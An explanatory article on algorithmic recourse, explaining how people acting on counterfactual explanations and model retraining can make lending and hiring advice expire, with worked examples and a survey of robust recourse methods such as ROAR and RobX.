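# How acting on explanations changes the data, and why explanations can mislead after a model is deployed

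## What explanations promise and why models are retrained

Algorithmic recourse is advice to people rejected by an automated model about what to change so that they succeed when they reapply. Lending is the standard example, but researchers also study hiring and university admissions. An institution bases the advice on the model it is using at the time of the rejection. But institutions regularly retrain their models on newer data, which include people who acted on the advice. If enough people did, the retrained model may weigh applicants' features differently, and an explanation that was accurate when it was given may no longer describe how the institution decides.

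### Scores and explanations

A scoring model takes features, which are recorded facts about an applicant, and returns a number. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that fits a model to past clients' financial features and records of who defaulted. The model estimates each new customer's default risk, and the bank lends if the risk is below a threshold.

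*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering interviews. In this example, a high score is good for the applicant. X stands for the features and Y for the true outcome, here whether the applicant is qualified. The model estimates h(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that a person with features x is qualified, and the company invites everyone for whom h(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold it chooses. The points where h(x) = t form the decision boundary. Training such a model means choosing its internal numbers, or weights, so that its scores fit the labels, which are the outcomes recorded for past cases.

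Applicants rarely see the weights, but they may get an explanation of their own result. Two kinds of explanation matter here. The first, a feature attribution, shows how much each feature contributed to the score. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the scoring model's behaviour around one applicant, and Shapley values, which divide the score among the features by a rule from game theory. An applicant might learn from an attribution that her short employment history lowered her score more than her income did.

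American credit law has long required lenders to give rejected applicants a related kind of explanation, the "principal reasons" for the decision, in practice no more than four (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*). One method in the official commentary is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. A lender may write "length of residence" on the notice without adding that the residence was too short, let alone by how much.

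A counterfactual explanation supplies what such a notice leaves out. It is a statement of the smallest change to a person's features that would have changed the model's decision. The idea entered this literature through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose example is a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 who would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Finding the counterfactual is an optimisation problem. For an applicant with features x, search over alternative features x′ and

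minimise cost(x, x′) subject to the model accepting x′, that is, h(x′) ≥ t.

The cost function is usually a distance between the old features and the new ones, and the choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, ordinary squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which is far off the scale, and an exam score of 20.6. They also tried a distance that adds up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. For the same student and model, this distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. It also tends to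 leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation short enough to read.

### From explanation to advice

A counterfactual only describes a decision already taken. It becomes recourse when the applicant treats it as advice, sets out to earn £45,000 and applies again. The distance in the formula then has to represent the recourse cost, which is the effort the person needs to carry out the advice.

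Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, adapted the problem for this purpose. They added a set of feasible actions, so that the search cannot recommend becoming younger or giving up a doctorate, and they measured cost in percentiles of the population. A cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. By default, the measure makes the convenient assumption that a shift of one percentile is equally hard for every feature, though they note that an expert could replace it. The output is a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset. For example, a hypothetical flipset for a rejected borrower includes cutting the number of credit cards from five to three.

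Their experiments also showed how much recourse depends on modelling choices that have nothing to do with the applicant. Using records of 30,000 credit card holders, they varied a setting that controls how many features the model uses. The error rate hardly changed, but the median recourse cost nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and under the stricter settings some people had no available action. These results were calculated from a data set, and nobody in it received or followed any advice.

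Ustun and colleagues argue that attributions cannot do this job because they do not identify a change that would reverse the decision, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. They are right that attributions offer no guarantees, but people may still act on them. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history of the American rules, which shows that lawmakers expected rejected applicants to learn from the notices where their credit standing was deficient.

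Even exact advice is harder to follow than the formula suggests, because one change in a person's life can alter several features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who raises his income by changing jobs resets his length of employment and may still be rejected. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features increase, and he may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

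The model also has to be the same when the applicant comes back, and the rest of the subject depends on this condition. The formula takes h as given. Wachter and colleagues computed their counterfactuals by holding the weights fixed and searching over the features. They recommended counterfactuals as a guide to future behaviour for models that vary little over time, or that the institution has "artificially frozen" for the individual. Ustun and colleagues included the condition in their definition of recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model".

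Treating the model as fixed was a reasonable simplification for the questions of 2017 and 2018. One group asked whether an explanation could be useful without disclosing the model, and the other asked whether a given model left people any way to change its decision. Later writers treated the simplification as a problem. Barocas and colleagues listed stability over time among the assumptions that users of these explanations easily overlook. Ferrario and Loi (2020) argued in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* that most real applications violate this assumption. Altmeyer, Giovan and colleagues (2023) found in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* that the field still worked largely with one person and one unchanging model, even though a 2020 survey they cite had already counted 60 recourse algorithms.

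### Why the model does not stand still

Owners retrain models because new data arrive and the old model's predictions get worse as the world changes. Ferrario and Loi regard never retraining as impractical. How often owners retrain depends on the use; an online shop, for example, has to retrain as soon as there are new products to recommend.

Recourse also takes time. The applicant gets advice, makes the change and then faces a decision, and the owner can retrain the model at any point in between. Closing a credit card takes days, but a master's degree, one of the two recommendations in König and colleagues' hiring example, takes a year or more. The longer advice takes to follow, the more likely the model is to change before the decision.

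The general name for what prompts retraining is distribution shift, a change in the data that a model meets. The joint distribution of features and outcomes factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

and either factor can move. Suppose a bank opens a branch near a university. Its applicants are now younger and poorer on average, so P(X) has changed, but a person with a given income and history is as likely to repay as before. Now suppose a recession arrives. The applicants may look just as they did last year, while fewer of them repay at any given income. That is a change in P(Y | X).

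The difference matters to anyone who has been given advice. If only P(X) changes, the correct score for a person with given features stays the same. A refitted model can still differ somewhat, because its training data contain more cases of one sort and fewer of another, but it is estimating the same quantity. When P(Y | X) changes, the correct score changes too, and a combination of features that used to justify acceptance may no longer do so.

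Shifts also differ in their causes. An external shift arises from outside events, such as the recession, a correction of faulty records, or the use of a model in a new region. A self-caused shift arises because people respond to the model or to its explanations. The literature often calls these shifts exogenous and endogenous. A self-caused shift can occur without any strategy on the applicants' part. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a bank charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use alters the data they predict. An owner who monitors incoming data can see that a feature has stopped predicting the outcome, but may not be able to tell from the data alone whether outside events or the owner's own advice caused the change.

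### Gaming and improvement

A self-caused shift affects the data differently depending on which features people change and how. A cause feature helps produce the true outcome, while an effect feature is only a result or sign of it. In the hiring example, a master's degree is a cause because studying for it teaches software engineering. Activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, is an effect because people who can program tend to post more.

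Correlations in past data do not show whether a feature causes an outcome or only predicts it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give the example of open-source contributions, which may go along with skill because skilled programmers contribute more or because contributing makes people skilled. Contributing more makes an applicant a better engineer only in the second case.

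Earlier work tended to lump together two responses to a scoring rule, improvement and gaming. Improvement raises the true outcome. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a student who studies and learns the material to get a better test score. Gaming raises the score without changing the true outcome, as when a job applicant installs a tool that posts trivial updates to GitHub every day. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early formal treatment, notes that gaming need not involve dishonesty or breaking rules, and that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping credit scoring secret.

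Miller and colleagues prove that whether a model invites gaming doesn't depend only on whether its features are causes or effects. A test score is an effect of knowledge, but students may respond to it by studying. People take the easiest route to a higher score, and sometimes that means changing the cause.

The two responses change the data differently. Suppose 100 applicants have busy GitHub accounts and 80 of them are qualified, while another 100 have quiet accounts and 20 of them are qualified. Everyone with a quiet account then installs the tool. The next data set has 200 busy accounts but the same 100 qualified people, so the share of qualified people among those with busy accounts drops from 80% to 50%. Both P(X) and P(Y | X) have changed. Now suppose the feature is a master's degree instead, with the same figures, and the degree itself accounts for the whole difference. The 100 people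 without one earn it, and 80 of them are now qualified. The number of degree holders has doubled, but 80% of them are still qualified, so only P(X) has changed.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove the general result behind this arithmetic. When a model uses only features that do not cause the outcome, people's responses can change both P(X) and P(Y | X). When it uses only causes, their responses change P(X) alone, provided those causes are independent of any unrecorded causes. König and colleagues reverse this result when they summarise it. The independence assumption is strong. If people who already held degrees were also unusually driven, and drive helps to make a good engineer, then those who take a degree on advice will be less qualified on average than earlier graduates, and P(Y | X) will change. The proof also assumes idealised applicants, who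 know the scoring rule and choose the change with the greatest net benefit to them. It does not establish how closely real applicants resemble them.

Researchers largely agree that advice can change the data, but they disagree about how to respond. Some would build a margin into the advice so that it still works under the next few models. Others would have institutions recommend only changes that make the applicant better qualified, partly in the hope of performative validity, which means that the advice still works after the model is retrained on data from people who followed it. Others leave the advice unchanged and look for a way of retraining that converges on a stable model. Still others suggest that the institution explain less, or accept anyone who has followed its advice.

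## How acting on an explanation can make it false

All of these proposals respond to the same feedback loop. An institution explains its decisions, and some of the people it rejected change the features it named. The institution then retrains its model on their new records, which leaves the earlier explanation out of date. The loop repeats when the institution explains the new model's decisions to the next people it rejects.

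In 2019, Barocas and colleagues suggested that borrowers might change their behaviour "en masse" because of lenders' past explanations, forcing the lenders to retrain their models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated many rounds of this loop in *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users*. They listed labelling as a separate step between the users' response and the retraining, since the model can only learn from outcomes that someone records.

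The loop is a case of performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that economic forecasts were invalid because they influenced the outcomes they predicted. A prediction can help bring about what it predicts, as content recommendations can, or make itself false, as a traffic prediction can when drivers avoid the road where they expect a jam. Explanations of a scoring model can make themselves false too. When a company reveals that a feature identifies good candidates, other people have a reason to acquire it, and good candidates may then make up a smaller share of those who have it.

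### A worked example

This example uses invented figures in a setting borrowed from König and colleagues. A company has 1,000 applicants for software engineering jobs. Of these, 400 show high coding activity online, and 80% of them are skilled. The other 600 show little activity, and 20% of them are skilled. The company's model uses only activity, so everyone in a group gets the same score. The company invites a group if at least 50% of its members are skilled. It invites the 400 active applicants and tells the other 600 that it would have invited them if their activity had been high.

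The company may hope that the quiet applicants will now write more code. But it has named a feature, and people can often change a feature in several ways. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of this gap between features and actions. Suppose that a random fraction f of the quiet applicants install a script that posts trivial updates, and that they gain no skill from it. This moves 600f people into the active group, of whom 120f are skilled. The skilled share of the active group becomes

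s(f) = (320 + 120f) / (400 + 600f).

The share among those who stay quiet stays at 20%, because the script users are a random sample of the quiet group. The company then retrains on the new data. For simplicity, we assume it knows who is skilled, including among the people it rejected.

| Fraction running the script | Size of active group | Skilled people in it | Skilled share | Gap to quiet group | Does the advice work after retraining? |
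|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 60 points | Yes |
| 0.25 | 550 | 350 | 64% | 44 points | Yes |
| 0.5 | 700 | 380 | 54% | 34 points | Yes |
| 2/3 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 30 points | Yes, barely |
| 0.75 | 850 | 410 | 48% | 28 points | No |
| 1 | 1,000 | 440 | 44% | No quiet group left | No |

The turning point comes when 400 people, two thirds of the quiet group, use the script. The active group starts with 320 skilled people, 120 more than the company's rule requires. Every 100 script users add 20 skilled people but raise the requirement, initially 200, by 50. This reduces the surplus by 30, so it reaches zero at 400 script users.

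Horowitz and Rosenfeld give the general formula for the new share. After people game a feature, the outcome rate at each value is an average of the rates at people's original values, weighted by how many people came from each. In the hiring example, it is an average of 80% and 20%, with weights of 400 and 600f. They also note that collecting more data cannot undo the mixing. Once script users and genuine programmers have the same recorded activity, a model that uses only activity cannot distinguish them.

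The figure of two thirds depends on the assumptions. If only unskilled applicants ran the script, the skilled share of the active group would fall to 50% after 240 of them, or 40% of the quiet group, joined it. Under the original assumption about who runs the script, a company that required a skilled share of 60% would reject the active group once more than a third of the quiet applicants ran it. A company that required 40% would always accept the group, because its skilled share cannot fall below 44%, the rate among all applicants. Old records can also delay the failure. Suppose the company pooled the new data with an equal number of records from before it gave the advice. Even if every quiet applicant ran the script, the active group would be 54% skilled in the pooled data, and the advice would survive that round of retraining.

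### How the explanation fails in stages

Suppose that half of the quiet applicants run the script and reapply before the company retrains. The explanation still describes the model correctly, and the advice works. But the model still gives each active applicant an 80% chance of being skilled, when the true figure is now 54%. The company used to invite 400 people, of whom 80 were unskilled, and now invites 700, of whom 320 are unskilled.

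An explanation can therefore be accurate about a model and still mislead someone who wants to know what skilled engineers are like. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for Shapley values by computing them in two ways. One method credits only features that the model uses, while the other also credits unused features that correlate with them. In a model of five-year mortality that left out body mass index, the second method still gave body mass index part of the credit.

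Chen and colleagues recommend giving loan applicants explanations that are true to the model. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking that was true to the model. But the test measures only the change in the model's prediction, so an explanation that pointed applicants to an easily faked feature could do well on it.

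Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated how a model's accuracy falls when people respond to it. Using one semi-synthetic and one real credit data set, they compared a model trained without regard to recourse with models that allowed for people's responses. The first model did progressively worse relative to the others as the simulated responses grew stronger. A formula generated both the borrowers' actions and the effects on their outcomes, so the simulation cannot show how strongly real borrowers would respond.

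Now suppose the company retrains while half of the quiet applicants are running the script. The new model gives active applicants a score of 54%, which is still above the threshold, so the advice still works. But the gap between the groups has fallen from 60 points to about 34, so a 60-point attribution from before the retraining now overstates the feature's effect on the score.

With some attributions, the people who most need to know about this change would not see it. For a linear model, the version of the Shapley value that is true to the model equals the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. After retraining, an active applicant's Shapley value falls from plus 36 points to plus 10. A quiet applicant's stays at minus 24 points, because her score is still 20% and the average score is still 44%. She could not tell from her attribution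 that moving to the active group would now raise her score by 34 points instead of 60.

Some evidence on how well attributions survive retraining comes from *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), which used a public data set of real transactions and a detector that flags unusual ones as possible fraud. Ozechi took explanations from a detector trained on early transactions, replaced the five features that each explanation ranked highest with typical values, and recorded how far a retrained detector's score moved. Replacing the features from old explanations moved the score 72% to 77% as far as replacing those from fresh explanations, and at least 13 times as far as replacing randomly chosen features. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not grow over four successive periods. Ozechi concludes that old explanations become less precise but remain valid.

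That conclusion only partly applies to the hiring example. The drift in the fraud data did not come from people following explanations, and Ozechi's tests detected no change in P(Y | X). The detector also learns without fraud labels, so it could not have learned that a feature was no longer related to fraud. However, Ozechi found that features ranked similarly from one period to the next even as the explanations became less accurate. The hiring model is an extreme case of this, because its only feature ranks first whether it is worth 60 points or 34.

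Once more than two thirds of the quiet applicants run the script, the advice stops working. At three quarters, only 48% of the active group is skilled, and the retrained model rejects the whole group. The 450 people who followed the advice are therefore turned down when they reapply. The original 400 also lose their invitations, although 320 of them are still skilled. With only this feature, the company would invite nobody. A real company would turn to other features, and its next explanations would be based on those instead.

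In the hiring example, the second rejection is correct, because a group that is 48% skilled should fail under the company's rule. A better learning algorithm would therefore not make the advice work. Ferrario and Loi call a second rejection of this kind an "unfortunate counterfactual event" and attribute it to a retrained model that has not properly learned the counterfactual and so gives the wrong answer, which is not what happens here.

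### When the advice keeps working

The result is different if following the advice makes people skilled. Suppose that the quiet applicants raise their activity by working through a demanding programming course and publishing their code, and that 80% of those who do so are skilled by the end. The skilled share of the active group is then

(320 + 480f) / (400 + 600f) = 80%

for every value of f. The retrained model gives active applicants the same score as before, and the advice works however many people follow it. As long as some applicants stay quiet, the gap between the groups also remains 60 points, so the old attribution is still accurate. If everyone takes the course, the number of skilled applicants rises from 440 to 800.

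The advice would still be sound if the course helped much less. If only 30% of those who took it ended up skilled, compared with 20% before it, the active group would be 50% skilled once all 600 had joined. But its score would have fallen from 80%, and an explanation that quoted the old score would be out of date. The fact that the advice is still sound therefore doesn't show that the explanation behind it is still accurate.

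### Three routes to failure

In the script case, the advice fails because the feature no longer indicates what it used to. Avasarala and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. In their lending example, a borrower opens dummy credit card accounts to raise her credit score. As more people do this, the lender has to keep redesigning its model, and its recommendations become "moving goalposts".

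Advice can also fail because the acceptance bar moves, even if the feature is as informative as before. Suppose everyone takes the programming course and the active group stays at 80%, but the company raises its requirement to 85%. The advice no longer works, even though nobody has gamed anything. When places are limited, the bar can also rise without a policy change, as in an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025). Rejected candidates aim for a score of 0.51, but one still misses out because others improved at the same time and a new candidate arrived with a higher score.

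Finally, an explanation can become false because the fitted model changes for other reasons. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that an explanation may fail after an external shift, and even after retraining on the same data. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, also list changes to the model's settings or architecture, and the removal of records that have expired or that someone has asked to have deleted. Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable to such changes because the search looks for the smallest change that works, which often places the applicant only just inside the decision boundary. A small movement of the boundary can then reverse the result.

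Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, used artificial data to measure how outside change affects explanations. They trained classifiers on 1,000 cases, generated counterfactual explanations, and then kept training the classifiers on 2,000 further cases while the true rule gradually changed. In one data set, the boundary between the classes rotated, and by the end only 29% of the original explanations still worked for a linear classifier and 35% for a classifier based on decision trees. In another data set, with a milder change, 99% to 100% still worked.

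All of these explanations came from a method designed to withstand changes to the model, but that design alone did not guarantee that they would last. The difference between the two data sets suggests that explanations do not go out of date at a standard rate. Nobody in the simulation acted on an explanation, so the study did not measure how much a shift caused by such actions would add.

### False explanations and expired explanations

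An applicant who follows a company's advice and is still rejected may think that the company misinformed her. It did if the explanation was false, meaning that it misdescribed the model when the company gave it. A lender would give a false explanation if it blamed a rejection on a feature its model did not use, which could happen if it presented the second kind of Shapley value in Chen and colleagues' study as an account of the model. An expired explanation was accurate when the company gave it but no longer describes the model in use.

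A counterfactual explanation such as "We would have invited you if your activity had been high" describes a past decision by a particular model, and it stays true whatever the company does later. It does not support the statement "Raise your activity and we will invite you", which is a prediction about a model that the company may not have trained yet. An applicant deciding whether to spend a year on a course needs to know whether that prediction is true, but it can become false when people act on the explanation and the company retrains.

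The applicant may have no way of noticing that the explanation no longer holds, because her letter reads the same as before. Kostrzewa and colleagues write that explanations can "silently become invalid". Ozechi recommends tying each explanation to the model that produced it and generating a new one after every update. This would help people who have not yet acted, but it would do less for someone halfway through a degree, who cannot get back the time already spent.

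An explanation can also be accurate when the company sends it and still be misleading. Suppose the company plans to retrain in six months and has good reason to expect that most of the 600 quiet applicants will run the script. It can then foresee that its advice will fail for anyone who reapplies after the retraining. If only one quiet applicant followed the advice, the active group would still be almost 80% skilled and the retrained model would accept her. The advice fails because 600 people receive it, and the standard method calculates each person's counterfactual as though nobody else will act.

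## The view that advice should be built to survive model updates

The standard method's advice also tends to take applicants only just past the decision boundary. One remedy is to recommend somewhat more than the current model requires. Researchers call advice with this safety margin "robust recourse."

Staff who explain a rejection may not know when the institution will retrain its model, which data it will use or which way the decision boundary will move, and they may have no influence over any of this. The applicant knows even less, and she loses time and money if an update makes the advice invalid. Robust recourse therefore adds a margin to the advice, just as engineers who cannot predict the load on a bridge build it to carry more than they expect. This approach is also easy to adopt, because an institution can calculate the margin for one applicant at a time, without changing its model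 or finding out which features cause the outcome.

### How often updates invalidate advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) opened the question in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* by measuring how often advice fails after a model is updated. They trained a model on one data set and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained a second model, with the same settings, on a shifted version of the data and counted how often the second model rejected people who had followed the advice perfectly. One pair of data sets held bail records from 1978 and 1980, another held school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and the third held the German credit data, a widely used set of about 1,000 loan applicants, before and after coding errors were corrected.

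Model updates invalidated anywhere from none to all of the advice. On the bail records, a logistic regression (a simple linear model) was 94% accurate before the update and 95% accurate after it, yet the update invalidated 97% of the advice from Ustun and colleagues' method and 98% from Wachter and colleagues' method. With a model built from decision trees on the same records, less than 1% of the advice failed. On the credit data, updating one type of model invalidated all the advice from Ustun and colleagues' method and none from Wachter and colleagues' method. Advice based on a causal model of the credit data was generally no safer, since 96% of it failed in one case and none in another.

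These results do not establish a typical failure rate, but they show that an accurate model can still invalidate nearly all of the advice from the model it replaced. The school comparison, in which the failure rate never fell below 30%, is weaker evidence because it used only 129 students from one country and 122 from the other, and because few institutions would update a model by replacing its data with another country's.

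Rawal and colleagues also proved that advice is more likely to fail when it recommends a smaller change. The size of a recommended change has two parts, the distance to the decision boundary and the distance beyond it. If the first part is the same on average for two recommendations, the smaller change must end closer to the boundary, where a random movement of the boundary is more likely to overtake it. Methods that minimise the size of the change therefore tend to produce fragile advice. The assumption about the first part matters because a change can also be large when it takes an indirect route to the boundary, and that extra distance doesn't make the advice more likely to survive.

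Their other main result is a lower bound on the risk. Suppose that a linear boundary moves by a distance δ against the applicants while staying parallel to its old position. Suppose also that the search for a counterfactual, once past the boundary, has the same chance ρ of stopping at every step. The distances beyond the boundary then follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ, and the share of advice that fails is

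1 − e^(−ρδ).

If the boundary moves against the applicants by the average distance that the advice takes them past it, 63% of the advice fails. If it moves a tenth as far, about 10% fails. Any movement against the applicants makes some advice fail, and Rawal and colleagues argue that the share is at least as high when the boundary is curved. These figures assume, for convenience, that the search has a constant chance of stopping. If the search always found the cheapest change, it would stop exactly on the boundary, and any tightening would invalidate everyone's advice. If the boundary moved in the applicants' favour, all of the advice would survive.

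### How ROAR adds a margin

The first method designed to solve this problem was ROAR, short for Robust Algorithmic Recourse, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) introduced in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. It chooses new features x′ to

minimise [ the largest value, over all δ in Δ, of loss(w + δ, x′) ] + λ · cost(x, x′).

Here w stands for the model's current weights, δ for a change in them, and Δ for the set of changes the adviser wants to guard against. The loss is high when the changed model gives x′ a low score. The number λ sets how much the applicant's effort matters relative to the risk of rejection.

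ROAR starts from the applicant's current features. It finds the permitted change in the weights that would be worst for her, then moves her features a small step in the direction that most improves the result under those weights. It repeats both steps with her new features until the result stops improving. For a complicated model, ROAR first uses LIME to build a linear approximation around the applicant.

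A linear score with one feature shows how much extra the margin requires. Suppose a lender scores applicants only on savings, gives half a point for every £1,000, and accepts anyone with at least one point. An applicant with £1,000 needs another £1,000. If the weight of 0.5 might fall by as much as α before she reapplies, she needs savings of 1/(0.5 − α) thousand pounds to be sure of acceptance.

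| Largest fall in the weight (α) | Lowest possible weight | Savings needed | Amount she must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | £2,500 | £1,500 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | £3,333 | £2,333 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | £5,000 | £4,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No amount is enough | – |

Protection against the first 0.1 costs her £500, but extending it from 0.3 to 0.4 costs £5,000. (This example insists on acceptance under every permitted model. ROAR only penalises rejection, so with a high λ it can return cheaper advice that some of those models would reject.)

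Most scores use several features, and Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, worked out the worst case for them. If every weight can move by up to α, the worst model lowers the weight of each feature on which the applicant has a positive value and raises the weight of each feature on which she has a negative one. Her worst-case score is therefore

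w·x′ − α(|x′₁| + |x′₂| + … ).

The second term includes features that she is not changing, so she has to make up for possible changes in the weights of her age or employment history as well as her savings.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the two versions of the German credit data, on data about American small business loans from earlier and later years, and on data about students from two Portuguese schools. They let each model weight change by up to 0.1. The table shows their results for logistic regression. Cost is the sum of the changes in the features after rescaling, and the percentage is the share of advice that led to a favorable prediction from the second model.

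| What changed | Wachter and colleagues' method | Ustun and colleagues' method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records corrected | Cost 1.02, 54% valid | Cost 0.85, 53% valid | Cost 3.13, 94% valid |
| Later business loans | Cost 3.57, 31% valid | Cost 1.50, 16% valid | Cost 3.14, 98% valid |
| A different school | Cost 8.37, 29% valid | Cost 5.29, 43% valid | Cost 10.88, 67% valid |

The gain in validity is large. Upadhyay and colleagues say that ROAR achieves it without substantially raising costs, but in their own results ROAR's advice cost between two and nearly four times as much as advice from Ustun and colleagues' method. ROAR's advice also didn't always work on the current model. When they used a neural network on the credit data, 22% of the recommended changes failed even before the model was updated.

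### Whether a better calculation makes the margin cheaper

Part of that cost could come from ROAR's search, which may settle on advice that is better than anything nearby but not the best available. Kayastha and colleagues found the first method that provably gives the best robust advice for linear scores when each weight can move by up to α. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, then considered a tighter limit, under which the changes to all the weights must add up to no more than α. The worst model now spends the whole allowance on the feature where the applicant has her largest value. With d features there are only 2d such models to check, and the best advice for each is easy to compute. (Kyaw and colleagues state the result for a wider family of limits, but in general the worst model changes a single weight only when the limit applies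 to the total.)

They compared methods by price, the total that ROAR tries to minimise, including the loss and the applicant's effort. For logistic regression under the tighter limit, ROAR's price was between 21% and 2,500% above the best possible. Much of the burden that earlier experiments attributed to robustness therefore came from a poor search.

Kyaw and colleagues also found that letting every weight move by α, instead of limiting the total change to α, raised the best possible price by 14% to 210%. With neural networks, it raised the price at least eighteenfold. But advice designed for the limit on total change protects against smaller model changes. The business loan data have 28 features, so a limit of 0.1 on each weight allows a total change of about 2.8, 28 times as much as a limit of 0.1 on the total. For neural networks, no method they tested produced advice that always survived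 the worst permitted model.

Another way to make robust advice less demanding is to use what the adviser knows about the next model. Kayastha and colleagues let the adviser supply a forecast and choose how far to trust it. In the savings example, a lender might expect the weight to fall to 0.4 but be unable to rule out 0.2. It would recommend £2,500 if it fully trusted the forecast and £5,000 if it ignored the forecast. In their experiments, giving up a little worst-case protection often made the advice much better when the forecast was right. However, they made the forecasts by altering the current model or the actual future one, so the experiments do not show how well a lender could forecast. They also found, as earlier researchers had, that the recommended changes can become much larger as validity approaches 100%.

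### Which updates a margin covers

Retraining can move a model's weights further than the limit assumed for mathematical convenience. Two neural networks can have very different weights and still make similar predictions. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against the same set of updates. The updates included small random changes to the weights, retraining from a new random starting point, adding or deleting records, and changing the size of the network.

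One method comes with a guarantee against small changes in the model's weights. On a breast cancer data set, 94% of its recommendations survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new starting point. The retraining result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covered only the mildest kind of update in the test. Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data.

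The most reliable method, RobX, checks whether the current model also gives high scores to people with slightly different features, and places no limit on the weights. If the scores aren't high, it moves the recommendation towards a past case that the model accepts securely. More than 99% of its recommendations survived every kind of update on every data set, but they also required the largest changes from people. On home equity loan data, a stricter setting raised the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the advice noticeably more robust. Counting only the advice that worked on the original model made ROAR look better than it was. On wine quality data, only 73% of ROAR's recommendations worked on the original model. Of those, 93% survived the update, so 68% of all its recommendations worked both before and after.

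RobX's figure applies to routine retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba took their additional records from the same population as the original ones and changed labels only at random. They did not change the true rule, as Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba did in the drift simulation where most of the robust advice failed. Among newer methods, *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a search for features that many plausible models would accept, and *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a guarantee for model changes of a stated size. The adviser still has to decide which models are plausible, or how large a change to expect.

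### Training models whose explanations change less

A margin can protect a counterfactual but not a feature attribution, because an attribution doesn't recommend a particular change to which a margin could be added. An applicant who learns that income lowered her score the most may try to raise her income, but the next model may give more weight to her credit history. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, addressed this by changing how the institution trains its model.

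They first showed that the distance between the old and new weights is at most

√(L · D / γ) + C,

where D is the distance between the old and new data, L measures how sharply the old model responds to small changes in its inputs, and C is a small constant. The symbol γ stands for weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term. They then limited how much a given change in the weights can alter an explanation. For a simple neural network, this limit is lower when the weights are small and when the model has low curvature, meaning that its response to a feature bends gently and has no sharp corners. These are upper limits, so they identify conditions that keep explanations stable but do not prove that explanations will change without them.

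The experiments agreed with the theory. Meyer and colleagues trained a network on life expectancy data by country from before 2012, retrained it on all years, and measured how much its sensitivity to each feature changed. The average change was 0.295 without weight decay and 0.003 with their strongest setting, while accuracy stayed similar. Part of this reduction may be because weight decay shrinks the sensitivities themselves, which leaves less to change. Using a smoother network also reduced the change, but by less.

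They also found that ordinary attributions can be unstable. They retrained a network on the home equity loan data after adding a little random noise, and compared the five most important features for each applicant before and after. The same five features appeared with the same signs for only 9% of applicants with SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, and 7% with LIME. About 70% of the individual features recurred with SHAP and 66% with LIME, so the typical applicant would have seen a partly different list. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanation over small variations in the applicant's features, kept the whole list intact for 90% of applicants.

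Meyer and colleagues' advice to use as much weight decay as accuracy allows is easy to follow, and it would remove some unnecessary changes. There is little need for a model's reasoning to change in response to random noise. But when the relation between features and outcomes has really changed, an accurate model has to change too. A training method that prevented this would keep the explanations stable by making the decisions worse.

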